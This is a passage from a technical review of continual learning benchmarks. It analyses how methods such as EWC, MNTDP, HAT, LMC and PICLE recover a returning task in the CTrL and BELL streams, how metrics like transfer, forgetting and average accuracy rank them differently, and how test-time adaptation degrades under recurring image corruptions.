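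Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, made CTrL harder by giving the model the task number only during training. At test time, the model selects the output layer for which the input is most familiar. Results from this set-up are not directly comparable with results from models that also get the task number at test time, even on the same stream.

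Each model goes through a stream once, but it can make many passes over a task's data before moving on, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's main experiments did not allow. Veniat and colleagues enlarge the training data with randomly shifted crops and mirror images. Mirroring suits photographs better than digits, because a mirrored 2 is not a valid digit.

Each task has its own settings, chosen by trying two learning rates, which set the size of the weight changes, and three strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Training stops when validation accuracy has not improved for 300 steps, and the model returns to the point where that accuracy was highest. This procedure is realistic because a continual learner has no access to later tasks while training on the current one. It also means that the amount of training on the distractors, and therefore the damage they do, can vary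 between methods.

On the return task, this procedure uses only 30 validation images, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, chance will typically put its measured accuracy off by about 7 points, so the choice among six combinations of settings and many stopping points is partly luck. Veniat and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in the 100-task stream, where small tasks have 15 validation images, by adding four altered copies of each image. They don't mention doing so for the colour stream. The validation images are also labelled, so the model's recovery uses 80 labelled examples rather than 50.

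Veniat and colleagues made exceptions for EWC and for HAT, which learns a mask over the network for each task. They tuned both on whole streams, running each stream repeatedly and picking the settings that worked best overall. They did this for HAT because they used its original code, and for EWC because its main setting is the strength of its penalty. A penalty can only hinder learning of the current task, so tuning on that task alone favours a penalty close to zero, and the model then forgets heavily. According to their results tables, they also tuned one version of experience replay on whole streams.

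They acknowledge that this gives EWC and HAT an unfair advantage. It matters especially when the first task returns, because an experimenter who has already run the full stream can pick a penalty strong enough to preserve the weights the last task will need.

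## The CTrL results: four scores that rank the same methods differently

When the digits returned on a new background colour, the best method Veniat and colleagues tested classified 95% of them correctly. The worst classified 39% correctly, well below a fresh network trained on the same 50 images. The table gives their 2020 results for seven methods, all of which had reached an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98 on the first task. Negative numbers in the forgetting column mean that accuracy fell.

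| Method | Accuracy on return task | Accuracy drop | Transfer score | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 0.60 | −0.39 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.57 | −0.41 | −0.03 | 0.18 | −0.31 |
| Frozen network, new output layer | 0.39 | −0.59 | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Frozen network, new input layer | 0.95 | −0.04 | +0.35 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| EWC | 0.87 | −0.12 | +0.27 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
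| MNTDP-D | 0.62 | −0.36 | +0.02 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Wide HAT | 0.67 | −0.30 | +0.07 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

The frozen network with a new input layer has by far the best transfer score but ranks fourth in average accuracy, behind the independent models. EWC ranks second in transfer and sixth in average accuracy. Five of the seven methods tie on forgetting, including both the best and the worst at regaining the digits. Only the accuracy drop and the transfer score rank the methods in the same order.

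### How each method handles the new colour

The independent models are the baseline. A new network trained on about five images of each digit reaches 0.60. Plain fine-tuning reaches 0.57, so its early training on 4,000 digit images gave it no measurable advantage when the digit task returned.

The two frozen networks train all their weights on the first task. Each new task then trains its own version of one layer, while the other layers stay fixed. In one network this is the output layer, which turns features into class labels. In the other it is the input layer, which reads the pixels and holds only 1,856 of the network's roughly 607,000 weights.

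A new input layer is well suited to handling a colour change. If the background goes from pure red to pure green while the strokes stay white, the new images are the old ones with the red and green channels swapped. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values in a small patch, so swapping its red and green weights makes it respond to the new images exactly as it did to the old ones. The rest of the old classifier then works unchanged. The colours in CTrL may not differ by a simple channel swap, but 50 images were enough to find an input layer that brought accuracy back to 0.95.

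A new output layer can't make this repair. The fixed first layer still passes on distorted features, and the new layer's 650 weights have to be learned from those features with only five examples per digit. The result is 0.39, which is 21 points worse than training from scratch.

Veniat and colleagues also ran both versions without freezing the rest of the network. The version with a new output layer improved from 0.39 to 0.62, while the version with a new input layer fell from 0.95 to 0.70. Freezing therefore helps only when the frozen layers still suit the task.

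Other experiments show the same pattern. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took trained networks and retrained one block of layers at a time on a small set of altered data. On corrupted photographs, retraining only the first block beat retraining the whole network by almost 3% on average. When they renumbered the classes instead, retraining the last layer worked best. The early layers' advantage held with as few as one image per class and shrank as the data grew. *Seq-to-Final* (2024), a benchmark for models that adapt to a series of changes, likewise treats a red tint as a problem to fix near the input and flipped labels as one to fix near the output.

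In the network that scored 0.95, the shared layers never change after the first task, so the four distractor tasks cannot damage them. The score shows how much the colour change and the smaller dataset hurt this network, but almost nothing about how well it withstands unrelated training. EWC's 0.87 is more impressive in that respect, because EWC trained all its weights on the distractors and still started the return task close enough to a digit classifier to regain most of its accuracy.

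### MNTDP and HAT

MNTDP (Modular Networks with Task-Driven Priors) is Veniat and colleagues' own method. It builds each task's network from a chain of modules, some of which it may take from earlier tasks. When a new task arrives, the method proceeds in four steps:

1. It runs the new images through every earlier network and checks how well the resulting features group them by class. The network with the best features becomes the starting point.
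2. It forms several candidate networks. Each keeps some number of modules from the start of the old chain and uses new modules from there on.
3. It trains the new modules in each candidate, leaving the old ones fixed.
4. It keeps the candidate with the best validation result and adds that candidate's new modules to its library.

MNTDP-D, the deterministic version, trains every candidate separately. Veniat and colleagues describe seven modules, but *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* found six in the published code. Six modules give the seven candidates they report, ranging from an entirely new network to a complete copy of the old one.

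MNTDP never changes its old modules, so it cannot forget. It does need the task number at test time to look up the right chain of modules, as Ostapenko and colleagues point out. The recoloured digits call for a new first module followed by the old ones, but MNTDP's search leaves out that network. Once a candidate network uses a new module, every later module must also be new. Replacing the first module therefore means replacing all of them, which amounts to training a fresh network on 50 images. This is why MNTDP's score of 0.62 is close to the independent model's 0.60.

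Veniat and colleagues restricted the search this way because they expected related tasks to differ more often in their outputs than in their inputs. They present the colour stream as the case where that assumption fails. The assumption holds on the stream with shuffled labels, where MNTDP-D kept the first task's network, replaced only the output layer and recovered fully.

HAT (hard attention to the task) protects individual units instead of modules. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, by Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), the network learns a mask for each task, with a value close to 0 or 1 for every unit, and multiplies each unit's output by its mask value. Let a(i) be the largest mask value that unit i has had on any earlier task. On a new task, HAT multiplies the gradient for the weight between units i and j by 1 − min(a(i), a(j)). The weight therefore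 barely changes if earlier tasks relied on both units, but can change freely if either unit is unused. HAT also adds a penalty for using previously unused units, so that some remain for later tasks.

Under this rule, HAT can connect new first-layer units to old second-layer units, which MNTDP cannot do, but HAT still gained little from the earlier digits. The standard version scored 0.61 on the return task, and the wide version, with about six times the memory, scored 0.67.

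Even the wide version's +0.07 is hard to attribute to transfer. HAT's published code uses AlexNet, but the 0.60 subtracted from its score comes from a fresh ResNet, the network design behind most of the other results. AlexNet seems to do better on small datasets. In the more-data stream, whose first task has 400 CIFAR-10 photographs, wide HAT scored 0.41 on that task and the ResNet models scored 0.37, before any transfer was possible. MNTDP-D's transfer score on the recoloured digits is also higher with AlexNet (+0.07) than with ResNet (+0.02).

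One can roughly correct for this in the CIFAR-10 streams, because wide HAT's first-task results show how well its design does from scratch. It scored 0.54 on the return task of the less-data stream, 18 points above a fresh ResNet but only about 13 above its own score on a 400-image first task. The colour result can't be corrected this way, because no stream begins with 50 digits.

### The accuracy drop is the transfer score plus a constant

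In the notation of the accuracy matrix, where s(T) is the fresh model's accuracy on the return task,

R(T, T) − R(1, 1) = [R(T, T) − s(T)] + [s(T) − R(1, 1)].

The left side is the accuracy drop and the first bracket is the transfer score. The second bracket compares a fresh model on the return task with the original performance on the first task. On the colour stream it is 0.60 − 0.98 = −0.38 for nearly every method, so each accuracy drop in the table is the transfer score minus about 0.38. (The published figures differ by 0.01 here and there because of rounding.)

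The independent models cannot forget, but their accuracy still drops by 0.39, entirely because they learn the return task from 50 images instead of 4,000. The drop therefore does not measure forgetting.

In the more-data stream, the constant has the opposite sign because a fresh model improves from 0.37 with 400 images to 0.71 with 4,000. Every method in the results therefore shows a positive change, including those that learned the return task badly. EWC gained 0.05 by this measure, rising from 0.37 to 0.42, but its final score was 0.29 below the fresh model's.

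The constant is the same for all methods only if they learn the first task equally well. In the less-data stream, MNTDP-D with AlexNet scored 0.64 both on the first task and on its return, while EWC with ResNet fell from 0.72 to 0.71. Judged by the drop in accuracy, MNTDP-D with AlexNet did slightly better, but a lower starting accuracy is easier to recover. Its transfer score was +0.28, lower than EWC's +0.35.

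Veniat and colleagues themselves seem to have confused the transfer and accuracy-drop scores. When they started MNTDP from a randomly chosen earlier network instead of the most similar one, they reported that transfer fell from 0 to −0.2 on the less-data stream and from 0 to −0.3 with shuffled labels. But MNTDP-D's transfer scores on those streams were +0.36 and +0.33, while its accuracy drops were 0.00 and +0.01, so the reported figures are almost certainly accuracy drops. They also found that the altered method stopped sharing modules, which would lower its transfer score to about zero, not below it.

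### A different perturbation, a different winner

The next table compares transfer scores across the four streams that return to their first task.

| Method | New colour | Shuffled labels | Less data | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.13 |
| Frozen network, new output layer | −0.21 | +0.33 | +0.35 | −0.28 |
| Frozen network, new input layer | +0.35 | −0.12 | +0.29 | −0.34 |
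| EWC | +0.27 | +0.31 | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| MNTDP-D | +0.02 | +0.33 | +0.36 | +0.01 |
| Wide HAT | +0.07 | +0.14 | +0.18 | −0.10 |

The two frozen networks rank in opposite order in the first two columns. With shuffled labels, a new output layer recovers the first task's full 0.70, because only the class numbers have changed. A new input layer would have to alter pictures of horses until the fixed classifier classified them as whichever class used to have their new number. It reached 0.25, below the fresh model's 0.37.

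The less-data stream differs only in keeping the labels unchanged, and both frozen networks do well on it, at 0.71 and 0.65. So the new input layer collapses because of the changed labels, not because of the distractors or the smaller dataset.

When the first task returns with more data, methods that protect old weights do poorly. The frozen networks and EWC keep features learned from 400 photographs and end up around 0.4, while a fresh model reaches 0.71. MNTDP-D can keep as little of the old network as the data justify, and it is the only method in the table that avoids a loss.

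A method can have a negative transfer score and still benefit from the first task. EWC scored 0.42 on the last task when it had trained on those first 400 photographs, but 0.28 in the stream with no related task, which leaves them out. The frozen network with a new output layer scored 0.43 with them and 0.29 without. The transfer score doesn't show this 14-point gain because it compares both methods with a fresh model that has none of their restrictions.

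Rankings also shift when the tasks stay the same and only the trainable part of the network changes. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) ran five continual learning methods, including EWC and GEM, on five image datasets. They trained the last one, two, three or six blocks of a ResNet, or all eight, and ranked the methods by average accuracy each time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Mean τ ranged from 0.49 to 0.79, depending on the dataset.

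Five methods form ten pairs, so these values mean that changing the trainable depth reversed the order of 1 to 2.5 pairs on average. Some reversals involved methods with nearly equal accuracy, and Iordache and colleagues kept the same training settings at every depth, which may have favoured some combinations of method and depth. All their versions train the end of the network, so none trains only the beginning, the arrangement that did best on recoloured digits.

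### Average accuracy mostly measures the distractors

The return task is one of six, so it counts for a sixth of average accuracy. The new input layer recovers the first task almost completely, scoring 0.95 against the fresh model's 0.60, but this adds only (0.95 − 0.60)/6, or about 0.06, to the average.

The network with the new input layer nevertheless averages 0.09 below the independent models, so it must lose more on the four distractors than it gains on the return to the first task. Its average of 0.48 over six tasks is a total of 2.88. Neither method forgets, so both still score 0.98 on the original digits. Subtracting that 0.98 and the network's 0.95 on the return leaves 0.95 for the distractors, or about 0.24 each. The same calculation gives the independent models 0.46 per distractor. A digit classifier with a new input layer recognizes clothing and textures poorly, and the four distractors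 together count four times as much in the average as the return.

MNTDP-D's average accuracy is 0.03 higher than that of the independent models, which adds up to 0.18 over six tasks. The return task accounts for 0.02 of that total, and the distractors account for nearly all the rest. MNTDP-D averages about 0.50 on the distractors. Wide HAT, which has the highest average accuracy in the table, averages about 0.52 on them, possibly because its AlexNet architecture works better with small datasets. Wide HAT also uses 164 megabytes of memory, while the independent models use less than 15.

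Average accuracy is a reasonable score for someone who needs all six tasks, but it can mislead someone who wants to know whether the model recovered its first task. It ranks EWC below a frozen network, even though EWC scored 0.87 when the first task returned and the frozen network scored 0.39.

### Recovery without retention, and retention without recovery

Every method in the table except EWC and fine-tuning had zero forgetting, but their transfer scores differed. Preserving old knowledge doesn't help if the method can't apply it to the altered task. The network with a new output layer kept its original digit classifier intact, yet it did 21 points worse on the recoloured digits than a network with no earlier training on digits. In the shuffled-label stream, the network with a new input layer also forgot nothing, and its transfer score was −0.12.

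EWC shows the reverse, with a forgetting score of −0.14 and a strong recovery. The score is an average over five tasks, so the total loss in accuracy was about 0.70. Accuracy on the original digits could have dropped from 0.98 to 0.28 if the whole loss was on them, or stayed at 0.98 if it was all on the distractors. Veniat and colleagues don't report that accuracy separately, so we can't tell how well EWC could still classify digits in the original colour.

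Experience replay had a forgetting score of −0.17, close to EWC's, but its transfer score was zero. It did no better on the return task than a fresh model, even though it had kept 15 images of each original digit, three times as many as the return task supplied. The two methods thus differed by 27 points in how well they regained the task.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* that part of this mismatch comes from measuring transfer at the wrong moment. If a method restricts its own training to protect old tasks, its accuracy on a new task reflects both what it brought from earlier tasks and how much the restriction held it back. The results on CTrL's stream with no related task support this. The fresh model reached 0.71 on the last task, plain fine-tuning 0.57 and EWC 0.28. EWC is plain fine-tuning with a penalty added,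 so the penalty probably caused much of its shortfall.

They instead fit a linear probe before the new task begins, using only a few labelled examples per class. On several image benchmarks, this measure generally showed better transfer for methods that forgot less. One method was an exception when the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. It forgot more on the stream but kept more of its ImageNet ability.

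For recoloured digits, though, this probe would be misleading. With five images per class, it is almost the same as the new-output-layer baseline, which scored 0.39. With the same first-task training, the model scored 0.95 when its input layer could also change. Chen and colleagues mention that the test could instead retrain the whole network, which would avoid deciding in advance which part has to change.

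### Fifty images, single runs and unequal tuning

The scores depend heavily on the number of images in the return task. With 4,000 recoloured digits, a fresh network would probably reach about 0.98 again, leaving no room for any method to show transfer. With 50, a fresh network falls about 38 points short of the original performance. The new input layer closed 92% of that gap, EWC 71% and MNTDP-D 5%. These shares could change with 20 images or 500. Lee, Chen and colleagues found that retraining early layers loses its advantage as data grow, which suggests that the new input layer's lead would narrow with more images.

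None of the scores in the table measures how quickly a model relearns. Veniat and colleagues report a measure of learning speed, the mean test accuracy from before training through the first five updates, averaged over all tasks. On the colour stream it is between 0.10 and 0.13 for every method, barely above guessing. The new input layer, which ended at 0.95, gets 0.10. Five updates are too few to tell the methods apart, and averaging over six tasks would dilute any speed-up on the task that returns.

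The colour results also have no error bars. Veniat and colleagues give them only for the 100-task stream, which they built in three versions. With 10,000 test digits, the sampling error from the test set is about half a point, but the draw of 50 training images, the network's random starting weights and the choice of settings from 30 validation images could each matter much more. *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* later reports a rerun of the original set-up in which MNTDP-D's transfer score on this stream was +0.22 instead of +0.02. The ranking of MNTDP-D, wide HAT, fine-tuning and the independent models, which are all within ten points of each other, is therefore unreliable. The 56-point gap between a new input layer and a new output layer is much less likely to be due to chance, especially since the same explanation accounts for the reversal with shuffled labels.

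EWC's position is less certain because Veniat and colleagues tuned its penalty on whole streams, trying values between 1 and 10,000. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested how much such tuning inflates a method's results by choosing settings on one stream and applying them to another with the same structure but different data. In more than 8,000 experiments, all on class-incremental learning, most of the leading methods failed to reproduce their reported performance.

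It is unknown how much EWC gained on the colour stream from being tuned on the whole stream. Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, compared several ways of choosing settings, including repeated training over the whole stream, and found that none was consistently better than the rest on popular benchmarks. In a small comparison in CTrL, experience replay scored 0.60 on the recoloured digits whether Veniat and colleagues tuned it on whole streams or task by task. Advance knowledge of the stream did not produce a recovery there, though EWC may depend more on that knowledge because of its penalty.

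## Later tests of the same design: reruns and tasks built from pairs of images

Two groups later ran the stream in which digits return on a new background colour. Their results conflict with the original ones and with each other. Ostapenko and colleagues used the stream in 2021 to test LMC (local module composition), and Valkov, Srivastava and colleagues used it in 2023 to test PICLE, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning*. Like MNTDP, both methods build each task's network partly from frozen modules from earlier tasks. For comparison, Valkov and colleagues included HOUDINI, an older method that searches all combinations of old and new modules. The table gives transfer scores in percentage points, with standard deviations for the 2023 results.

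| Method | Original, 2020 | Ostapenko and colleagues, 2021 | Valkov and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMC | – | +15.6 | +17.4 ± 1.7 |
| PICLE | – | – | +16.3 ± 1.1 |
| MNTDP-D | +2 | +16.4 | −0.6 ± 5.0 |
| HOUDINI | – | – | −5.0 ± 3.6 |
| Online EWC | +27 | – | +3.8 ± 1.7 |
| Experience replay | 0 | – | −41.1 ± 6.3 |

### Why the reruns disagree

The original experiments used a small ResNet, while both later papers used a simpler network of four convolutional layers and an output layer. The change of network cannot explain the differences in MNTDP-D's scores, because it scored +16.4 and −0.6 with two nearly identical networks. With the ResNet, it scored +2 in 2020 and +22.1 when Valkov and colleagues returned to the original set-up.

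Random variation in training is also unlikely to explain the 17-point gap. Given the spread across six runs in one paper and three in the other, chance would typically put the two averages about 4 points apart. But both papers varied only the random parts of training, such as the starting weights, and kept the same data throughout, so their standard deviations leave out the effect of which 50 images the stream supplies. The training settings differed too. Ostapenko and colleagues chose theirs by average validation accuracy over the whole stream, while Valkov and colleagues fixed one learning rate and one weight decay for the new network. Either the images or the settings could explain the gap, and neither paper tests their effects separately.

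The baseline also rose, from 60% for a fresh network on the recoloured digits in 2020 to 76.9% in 2021, so the highest possible transfer score fell from 40 points to 23. MNTDP's +16.4 closes about three quarters of the gap between the fresh network and first-task performance, so comparing it directly with EWC's +27 from 2020 understates the result.

The negative scores for MNTDP-D and HOUDINI probably come from the small validation set. Both methods can use an entirely new network, as they did on the more-data stream, where they scored exactly zero. On the colour stream they must sometimes have selected a combination that did better than a new network on the 30 validation images but worse on the test set.

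Tuning may explain online EWC's lower transfer scores in the rerun. The original experiments tuned its penalty on whole streams, whereas Valkov and colleagues set it to 1,000 throughout. Its score also fell from +35 to +6.7 on the less-data stream and from +31 to +6.8 on the stream with shuffled labels. Both streams supply 400 images when the task returns, so the shortage of images on the colour stream isn't the main reason for the drop. The change of network could also have contributed.

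Replay's −41.1 is different, because replay scored slightly above zero on those two streams. By the last task, its memory holds about 750 old images and 50 new ones, but the proportions were the same in 2020, when it scored zero. Ostapenko and colleagues describe a problem that may be relevant with batch normalization, which their networks use to rescale internal values using running averages from recent training data. Forgetting was high when tasks shared these averages and the experimenters had not normalized each task's images first. Averages dominated by the 750 old images could also worsen the results on recoloured digits, and Valkov and colleagues do not mention normalizing the images.

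In 2021, with normalized images and a similar network, replay averaged 63.8% on the colour stream, against 63.1% for independent models. An average that high would be unlikely if replay had a 41-point failure on one of the six tasks, so that failure probably reflects the implementation more than replay itself.

### How LMC chooses old modules

An LMC module has two parts. One turns the module's input into features, as any layer does. The other is usually a small decoder that reconstructs the input from those features. The reconstruction error is low on inputs like the ones the module trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so it indicates how well the module suits an image. In each layer, LMC runs every module and takes a weighted sum of their outputs, with weights proportional to e^(−s), where s is a module's error score. For example, two modules with scores of 0.5 and 2.5 get weights of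 0.88 and 0.12.

If every module in a layer has an unusually high error, LMC adds a new module to that layer, starting with the layer nearest the input. It trains the new module partly to reduce the reconstruction errors of modules in later layers. The new module thus learns to turn unfamiliar inputs into features that the existing later modules can handle, which is what the recoloured digits require.

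Ostapenko and colleagues also tested digits in colours they had not appeared in during training, which CTrL does not do. Their stream had five tasks, each with two digits and its own combination of digit and background colours. After the last task, they tested every pair of digits in all five combinations. LMC did much better than EWC and MNTDP on pairings of digits and colours that were not in the training data. When the digit and background colours were swapped on zeros and ones, MNTDP scored 24 points below LMC. MNTDP must use the modules it stored for that task, which were trained on different colours, while LMC can use modules from a task that had the new colours.

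This is close to a test of retention under changed inputs, but Ostapenko and colleagues helped the models by choosing the training settings based on test results on the new combinations and by updating the batch normalization averages on unlabelled images before testing.

### When the model is not told the task

LMC chooses its feature modules without using the task number. At test time, one version uses the task number to select an output layer, and the other selects it based on how familiar the input is. On the return task of the shuffled-label stream, the version that uses the task number scored 59.8% ± 1.1, while the other scored 42.0% ± 21.9, slightly below a fresh network's 43.5%.

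The first and last tasks in this stream contain the same kinds of images, so LMC sends images from the last task to the first task's output layer, which assigns them the old class numbers. The very large spread suggests that some runs mostly used the right output layer and others mostly the wrong one. Without a task number, no method could avoid this problem entirely, because a model's accuracies on the two tasks cannot add up to more than 100% for any class whose number has changed.

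If the labels stay the same, confusing the two tasks does little harm and can help. On the colour stream, LMC scored 88.3% without the number and 92.5% with it, a difference well within the spread between runs. On the less-data stream, it scored higher without the number (63.0% against 60.0%) because it could use the output layer trained on 4,000 images instead of the one trained on 400. On the more-data stream, backward transfer was +2.3 points without the number. LMC could send the first task's images to the output layer it trained last, on 4,000 images, so performance on the first task could improve without any change to the old modules.

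MNTDP depends much more on being told the task. Ostapenko and colleagues made a version that runs every stored network and uses the one with the most confident output. Its average accuracy on the colour stream was 32.7%, against 67.9% for the ordinary version.

### Reusing early layers or late ones

PICLE's search covers two kinds of reuse. Perceptual transfer keeps old modules near the input and trains new ones after them, which suits a task with familiar images and new labels. Latent transfer keeps old modules near the output and trains new ones before them, which suits a task where the inputs have changed, as with recoloured digits, but the later processing can stay the same. MNTDP's search covers only perceptual transfer.

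For each new task, PICLE trains a fresh network and a few candidates of each kind, then keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. It cannot train every candidate because there are too many. With five modules per network and five earlier tasks, each module can be new or come from any of those tasks, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations.

To find candidates for perceptual transfer, PICLE runs the new images through the old modules. It summarizes the inputs each module was trained on by randomly projecting them onto 20 dimensions and fitting a Gaussian distribution. Working up from the input, it picks the module whose Gaussian gives the new inputs the highest probability, favoring modules from tasks it learned accurately. It then trains one candidate for each possible number of old modules to keep.

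This doesn't work for latent transfer, because the new early modules are untrained and so the late ones have no meaningful inputs. PICLE instead compares chains of late modules as functions, by feeding the same stored internal activity into all of them and measuring the distance d between their outputs. It assumes that chains with similar outputs will reach similar accuracy on the new task, and models the relation between two chains as σ² exp(−d²/2γ²), where σ and γ are constants fitted to the results so far. Each candidate it trains therefore helps it predict which untried chain is most promising. After finding the best chain, it tests how many of that chain's modules to keep.

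Valkov and colleagues also ran PICLE with only one kind of reuse at a time. On the colour stream, reusing late modules gave +16.3, as much as the full method, and reusing early ones gave +1.4. With the original ResNet, the scores were +32.6 and +24.7 for late and early reuse respectively. Late reuse was better with both networks, in line with the original result that a new input layer worked far better than a new output layer. This agreement is more convincing than any single score in the reruns. However, the +24.7 suggests that old early layers can still be useful after a colour change. The ResNet figures are less reliable than the others because they have no error bars and most other rows of the table repeat numbers from a different benchmark, apparently by mistake.

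### BELL: an image class joined to a pattern

A new background colour changes a task only slightly. Valkov and colleagues built BELL to change the images completely while keeping a later step of the task. Each input is a pair of images, and the answer is yes or no. The images come from one of nine sets of eight classes, drawn from digits, clothing, handwritten letters and Japanese characters. The class of the first image gives a row on an eight-by-eight grid, the class of the second gives a column, and a pattern on the grid determines the answer. Combining sixteen such patterns with the nine image sets gives 144 possible tasks.

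The network is divided the same way, with five modules that classify each image and three that turn the two classes into an answer. This makes it easy to separate old image recognition from an old pattern, but it also favours modular methods, because the module boundaries match how the experimenters built the tasks.

BELL also controls what the training data lack. In the stream with changed inputs, the last task repeats the first task's pattern with new images. Its 10,000 training pairs use all the available images but cover only 30 of the 64 grid positions. A fresh network can learn to recognize the images, but it has no examples for the other 34 positions, so it needs the first task's pattern to handle them. In streams that test perceptual transfer, the pairs cover the whole grid but use only 100 different images. By contrast, CTrL's 50 recoloured digits are too few for a fresh network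 to learn any part of the task well, so a good score there doesn't show which part the model reused.

The table shows transfer scores on the last task, averaged over three versions of each stream.

| Last task | PICLE | HOUDINI | MNTDP-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task again, with less data | +34.3 | +34.3 | +34.3 |
| First task's pattern, new images | +22.3 | +11.0 | +9.7 |
| First task's pattern, new input format | +23.7 | +30.3 | 0.0 |
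| Old images and old pattern in a new combination | +46.1 | +4.5 | +11.4 |
| First task again, after a poor first attempt | +12.0 | +1.5 | +1.7 |

All three methods do equally well when the first task returns unchanged, but their results differ when the inputs change. With new images, HOUDINI could in principle find the right modules, but Valkov and colleagues let it train only 21 of the 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) possible combinations. MNTDP-D's search excludes the right combination, so its gain must come from reusing early modules.

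In the stream with a new input format, the experimenters flatten each image of the last task into a plain list of pixel values. The old image modules can't process this format, so only the three pattern modules are reusable, which leaves 216 combinations. HOUDINI overtakes PICLE here, and even random search scores +25.7. This may be because PICLE considers only chains of late modules that an earlier task used together. That restriction saves a lot of searching in a large space, but it may exclude a better combination in a small one.

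Combining old parts in a new way is the hardest test for a method that searches for a single similar task. The last task's images first appear in task 2 and its pattern in task 4, but only ten training pairs combine the two. PICLE can reuse early modules from one task and late modules from another. MNTDP-D finds the right image modules but cannot combine them with the pattern modules from a different task.

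In the last row, the first task returns unchanged, but the model had little data for it the first time, so a method that reuses that task's own modules retrieves a poor solution. The second task has the same images, a different pattern and plenty of data, so the model learned more about the images from it. PICLE favors modules from accurately learned tasks and therefore reuses the second task's image modules, which accounts for most of its ten-point lead.

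Valkov and colleagues designed both BELL and PICLE. They report no standard deviations for the BELL scores, so small differences between methods mean little. PICLE's 35-point lead over MNTDP-D on new combinations is large enough to take seriously, and MNTDP-D's limited search explains it.

### Last-task transfer or average accuracy

Valkov and colleagues consider average accuracy less useful for comparing these methods because it includes earlier tasks on which the design allows no transfer. On the colour stream, for example, PICLE gains 16.3 points on the return task, but this puts its average only 2.9 points above that of the independent models.

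Their reason doesn't hold for every BELL stream. In the stream that combines old images with an old pattern, PICLE averages 12.7 points more than independent models, which adds up to 76 points over six tasks. The last task accounts for 46 of those points. Most of the other 30 probably come from task 4, which has the same images as task 1 and so allows transfer by design.

Last-task transfer does not measure how well a model does on the rest of the stream. On the rerun colour stream, online EWC's transfer score of +3.8 was above that of the independent models, but its average accuracy was only 24.5%, compared with their 65.4%.

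### Later use of the streams

*Continual Learning, Fast and Slow* (Pham, Liu and Hoi, 2022) tested a method on the CTrL streams that pairs a network for general features with a smaller one that adapts them to labelled data. The paper reports average accuracy and backward transfer but no score for the last task, so its results don't show how well the method recovered its accuracy on the digits. On the colour stream, without task numbers, the method averaged 61.6%, against 50.0% for replay. The paper also lists 63.1% for MNTDP when given the task number, the same as the independent models' score. Ostapenko and colleagues, whose set-up the paper followed, had found 67.9% for MNTDP.

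Few papers from 2025 or 2026 appear to use CTrL or BELL, even among those on closely related questions. *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning* (2025) studies how task order affects transfer, but it divides standard image collections into tasks that share no classes, so no task returns. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) tests a modular method on streams that include robot manipulation tasks and varied images of ImageNet classes.

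## Image corruptions that come round again, with no labels

When the digits returned in the CTrL stream, the model received 50 labelled images to relearn them from. Continual test-time adaptation supplies no labels after the original training. A classifier trained on clean photographs is given a stream of photographs corrupted by noise, blur or fog, and it adjusts itself while it classifies them. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the classifier is not told when the corruption changes.

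The corruptions are input perturbations because they change the image but not its correct label, so a blurred picture of a horse should still be classified as a horse. When blur comes back after other corruptions, the classifier may do better than the first time because it has already adapted to blur. It may also do worse because it has since been training on its own mistakes.

### Training on the model's own answers

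The mildest form of adaptation changes no trained weights. It recomputes the batch normalization averages from each new batch of images and carries nothing over to the next.

Tent, a method from 2021, also trains the classifier to be more confident, by lowering the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability given to class c. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Greater confidence helps if the favoured class is correct, but if it is wrong, the update strengthens the error, and there are no labels to correct it. Entropy also reaches its minimum when the classifier puts every image in the same class with complete confidence, which would make it useless.

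Other methods train a "student" network to match the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. After each update, the new teacher is β times the old teacher plus (1 − β) times the student, with β usually 0.999. The averaging smooths out bad updates, but Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that it only delays the damage. After n updates, the original weights make up a share β^n of the teacher, and past students make up the rest. CIFAR-10-C, a common test set, applies each of 15 corruptions to 10,000 images. In batches of 64, one pass takes about 2,344 updates, after which the original weights make up about 10% of the teacher. After a second pass, they make up about 1%. From then on, the teacher is almost entirely an average of students trained to match earlier teachers'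 predictions, including their mistakes.

In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) use a simple classifier to show how such mistakes can make classes merge. It sorts numbers into two equally common groups, centred on 0 and 2, and re-estimates each centre from the numbers it assigns to that group. At every step, they moved 10% of the numbers it had correctly placed in the upper group to the lower one. This raised the lower centre, so the classifier placed even more numbers in that group. Eventually the lower group contained all the data, and its centre was at 1.

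Groups that start close together merge more easily, and this also happened with photographs. One collapsed model labelled almost every animal "deer" and vehicles in general "airplane".

### Twenty visits to the same corruptions

Hoang and colleagues ran through the 15 corruptions at their highest severity 20 times in the same order: motion blur, snow, fog, shot noise, defocus blur, contrast, zoom blur, brightness, frost, elastic distortion, glass blur, Gaussian noise, pixelation, JPEG compression and impulse noise. Each corruption returned after 14 others. They also grouped the images so that each batch contained mostly a few classes, as a real camera might record many similar objects in a row.

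The table gives error rates in percent, so lower is better. ImageNet-C applies the same corruptions to photographs from 1,000 classes.

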